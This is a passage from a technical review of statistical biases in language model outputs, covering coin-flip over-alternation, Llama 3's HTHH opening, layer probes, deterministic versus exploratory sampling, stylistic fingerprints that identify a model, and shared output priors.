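A model could also be reciting memorised sequences. To check, Van Koevering and Kleinberg generated 50 lists per model, cut each after 4 or 10 flips, and asked the model to continue it. If the model were reciting, the continuation would match the original list. The new flips agreed with the old ones at only 46% to 54% of positions, and no continuation matched exactly.

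The pairs of neighbouring flips were more alike. The correlation between the pairs in the original ending and those in the new continuation ranged from 0.20 for GPT-3.5 to 0.79 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers conclude that models pick up the statistics of an opening and continue them, much as an induction head would. These correlations count against a fixed habit, because a model that switched 65% of the time whatever it had read would produce the same mix of pairs after every opening, even one full of repeats.

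But this kind of correlation can arise without any such effect. A model with a fixed tendency to switch would produce many HT and TH pairs and few HH and TT pairs both times, so the two sets of pair counts would look alike. An opening of four flips also contains only three pairs. The token probabilities after different histories are better evidence, and they differ between models. After a long run of one outcome, the Llama models became more likely to repeat it, whereas GPT-4 switched regardless of the run.

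Llama 3 is the clearest case of a model with a bias that a close relative lacks. It began 638 of 655 sequences (97.4%) with HTHH, which a fair coin would produce 6.25% of the time. It did so in every sequence at temperatures up to 0.6 and in 82% at 1.5. Llama 3.1 uses the same tokenizer but does not show this bias, so tokenization cannot explain it.

The researchers could read the 8-billion-weight versions' probabilities at each position. They reported these as entropy, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for an even split. Llama 3's first two flips had an entropy of 0 and its third had 0.92, so this smaller version had fixed only the first two flips, not all four. Llama 3.1's first flip had an entropy of 0.99, which corresponds to a split of about 56 to 44.

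The comparison between the smaller models is also more reliable than the one between the larger models, because one of the paper's lists of models gives a Llama 3 identifier for the larger Llama 3.1. The difference between the smaller two must come from training, but the origin of HTHH is unknown. HTHH was no more common than expected by chance in the sequences from the statistics forum, and less common than HTHT in all the large text collections.

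### Looking inside the layers

Van Koevering and Kleinberg used two methods to find where the choice between heads and tails arises in four small models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the next flip from the numbers in a given layer. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there.

| Model | Probe, first layer | Probe, last layer | Logit lens, first layer | Logit lens, last layer |
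|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | 88% | 18% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 73% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 73% | 31% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 61% | 39% | 66% |

The probes were nearly as accurate at the first layer as at the last. The logit lens was right less than half the time at the first layer and improved sharply only in the final quarter of the network. The researchers infer that a model encodes its next flip from the first layer, and that later layers gradually convert this encoding into an output.

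The results also fit a simpler explanation. The first layer contains little more than the current token, but in a sequence that usually alternates, a probe can predict the next flip from that token without the model having computed anything. The logit lens, applied to a layer that mostly represents "H", would tend to predict another H, which is usually wrong in these sequences. For Llama 3 8B, the lens was right 36% of the time, and always repeating the last flip would have been right about 35% of the time. If this explanation is correct, the measurements show that the preference reaches the output in the last layers, but not which components produce it.

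### D-models and E-models

Two models can produce similar lists by different processes. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write 100 numbers drawn from a stated distribution, and recorded the token probabilities at every step. One distribution gave the number 2 a probability of 70% and three other numbers 10% each. The other was nearly flat, with 20% for 4 and 10% for each other digit from 1 to 9.

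A D-model (D for deterministic) gives one number a probability close to 1 at each step and reaches roughly the right frequencies by changing which number that is. An E-model (E for exploratory) keeps the probabilities at each step close to the stated distribution. The researchers separated the groups mainly by e-score, the average of the highest probability at each step. D-models generally scored above 0.9. E-models scored lower, but always higher than the largest probability in the stated distribution, so they too boosted the most likely number.

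The next table gives the distance from the stated distribution, converted to the total variation distance used earlier.

| Model | Group | Each step, 70% target | Each step, flat target | Finished list, 70% target | Finished list, flat target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | D | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | D | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | D | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
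| DeepSeek-V3 | D | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | E | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | E | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | E | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | E | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The frequencies in the finished lists do not distinguish the groups. On the flat target, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o came almost equally close to the right frequencies, although DeepSeek-V3's individual predictions were much further from them. The paper's examples show how a list can come close to the target when the individual predictions do not. Llama wrote all its 1s, then all its 2s, and so on, while DeepSeek-V3 kept repeating the same block of numbers. Mistral's list looked irregular.

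Gu, Shen and colleagues tested whether D-models fill a quota by correcting themselves. If so, the further a number has fallen behind its target, the more its probability should rise at the next step. They found a correlation below 0.1 and concluded that the models follow a global plan instead. However, their test could detect only gradual correction. A model that writes ten 1s and then ten 2s fills its quota exactly but would also fail the test, because the probability of a 2 stays near zero while the shortfall of 2s grows, then jumps when the 1s are finished.

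The researchers checked for bias towards particular numbers by asking for random lists without stating a distribution. The results were close to uniform for every model except Llama, so a bias towards certain digits does not explain the errors in these lists, even though the same kind of bias is strong in single draws.

The division into D-models and E-models is useful, but how a model behaves seems to depend on the task too. On MMLU questions, where the model names one option, the highest token probability averaged 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B, lower than for any of the E-models (0.85 to 0.93). Gu, Shen and colleagues suggest that Llama becomes deterministic only after the first token. In Van Koevering and Kleinberg's coin sequences, however, the same Llama model stayed close to undecided, with an entropy of 0.88 to 0.95 at most positions.

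### Recognising a model from its text

Models differ enough in their ordinary writing that a classifier can tell them apart. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

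They then altered the responses and trained a new classifier each time:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy across five models |
|---|---|
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

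Word choice is therefore enough to identify a model, but it cannot be the only clue, because most of the signal remains after the text is translated. Models also differ in what they include and how they arrange it.

High accuracy can come from many small biases. Suppose one model writes heads 60% of the time and another 50%. A guess at which model wrote a single flip is right only 55% of the time, but a guess based on 100 independent flips is right about 84% of the time. A long response contains hundreds of word choices, and each may differ only slightly between models.

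Differences between models' outputs depend little on the decoding method and far more on the tuning data. When Sun and colleagues generated text from one model with different sampling methods, a classifier could tell any two methods apart at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Fine-tuning can therefore transfer one model's patterns to another, so such patterns belong to a particular model only in a limited sense.

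Identification is harder when the prompt fixes more of the content. *Beyond Via* (2026) used a similar method on academic abstracts that models had polished. Accuracy was about 80% to 90% for two models and about 60% for four.

At the other extreme, what a model writes about when given no topic can depend heavily on its family. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) prompted 16 open models with openings that had no topic, such as "Actually,", and left out the formatting that normally marks a user's request. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models most often wrote literature (9.1%). DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. The share of texts that got stuck repeating a phrase also varied, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen.

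A prompt of this kind gives almost no evidence, so the output depends mainly on what each model learned in training. Still, mathematics and programming were among the five most common topics in all four families. Kwon and Zou suggest that this is because the training data contains so much of both. They also found that a family's most common topics poorly predicted what it does well.

### What the models have in common

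Different assistants sometimes give almost the same answer. A user describes asking o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a funny joke in the forum post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* All three replied that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. When asked for their top fact about the ocean, all three said that it produces oxygen. When the user asked each for five more jokes, only one joke appeared in two of the lists.

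This evidence comes from only a handful of prompts, but it does not conflict with Sun and colleagues' results, because models can share a most likely answer and still word it differently, as o3 did by adding an emoji and offering another joke. The post and its comments suggest that models answer alike because they learn from published conversations with earlier models, because human raters reward the same safe choices, or because developers train on one another's outputs. Neither the post nor its comments test these explanations, although the fine-tuning experiments show that the last is possible.

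There is much better evidence that base models resemble one another. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They tried to predict the log-probability that each model gave to a word in a sentence from three simple measures:

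1. how common the word is;
2. how often it follows the preceding four words in a large body of text;
3. how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

A formula combining the three explained 86% to 98% of the variation between words at its peak, depending on the model. That peak came early in training, when the models relied heavily on how common a word was. The fit then fell, most in the largest models, but after the earliest steps it never dropped below 50%. Transformers and two other kinds of network went through the same phases, which suggests that next-word prediction itself causes them.

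The models also continued to give common words more probability than the preceding words justified. If "heads" is more common than "tails" in training text, this bias could contribute to the shared preference for heads, though the study did not examine coins. The unexplained variation, which can approach half of the total in large models, could reflect more complex learning as well as differences between models.

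Models can also favour common outputs when probability should be irrelevant. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and three other models on 11 tasks, most of which have a single correct answer that a simple procedure can find. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was unlikely. In one case it replaced "chanted" with the more probable "changed".

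They explain this with Bayes' rule. The best output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

With a cipher, only one output fits the input, so how common it is should not matter. But if a model estimates the fit imperfectly, it still gives other outputs some weight. Suppose the correct sentence gets a fit of 0.9 and a near miss gets 0.1, but the near miss is 20 times as common. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 for the correct sentence and 2 for the near miss, so the model gives the wrong answer. Predictions after a few coin flips combine evidence and prior in the same way.

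Models also do better on more common tasks. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used one of the three most common shifts of the alphabet, but under 3% of those that used any other shift. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so models share this tendency but differ in its strength.

McCoy and colleagues found that when models counted the words in a list, accuracy often rose at multiples of ten, which are common numbers in text. In experiments with 70/30 lists, a model's answer of 70 heads and 30 tails may therefore be right partly because those are likely numbers to write. A list with 71 heads and 29 tails would be a stricter test. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024 without extended reasoning, which the researchers acknowledge can raise accuracy considerably, so its percentages do not describe current systems.

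### Known and inferred causes

The strongest evidence for a mechanism comes from changing it and seeing the behaviour change. Sun and colleagues established in this way that tuning data can create or erase a model's recognisable style. Experiments that switched off induction heads provide the same kind of evidence, but it is still unknown how much those heads contribute when a large model processes a list of coin flips.

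Van Koevering and Kleinberg saw the choice of flip emerge in the late layers, near the output, and Gu, Shen and colleagues found the same for numbers in most of the open models they examined. In D-models, one number then kept a probability near 1, while in E-models the probabilities moved towards the target. Neither study altered the late layers to test whether the bias would disappear.

The causes of the other habits are inferences. Over-alternation may come from a general idea of what randomness looks like, but this is supported mainly by simpler explanations seeming unlikely, and one of the tests against them had nothing to block. The global plan in D-models has the same kind of support. Llama 3's HTHH opening is clearly specific to that model, and the comparison with Llama 3.1 narrows its cause to training but doesn't identify the stage or data responsible.
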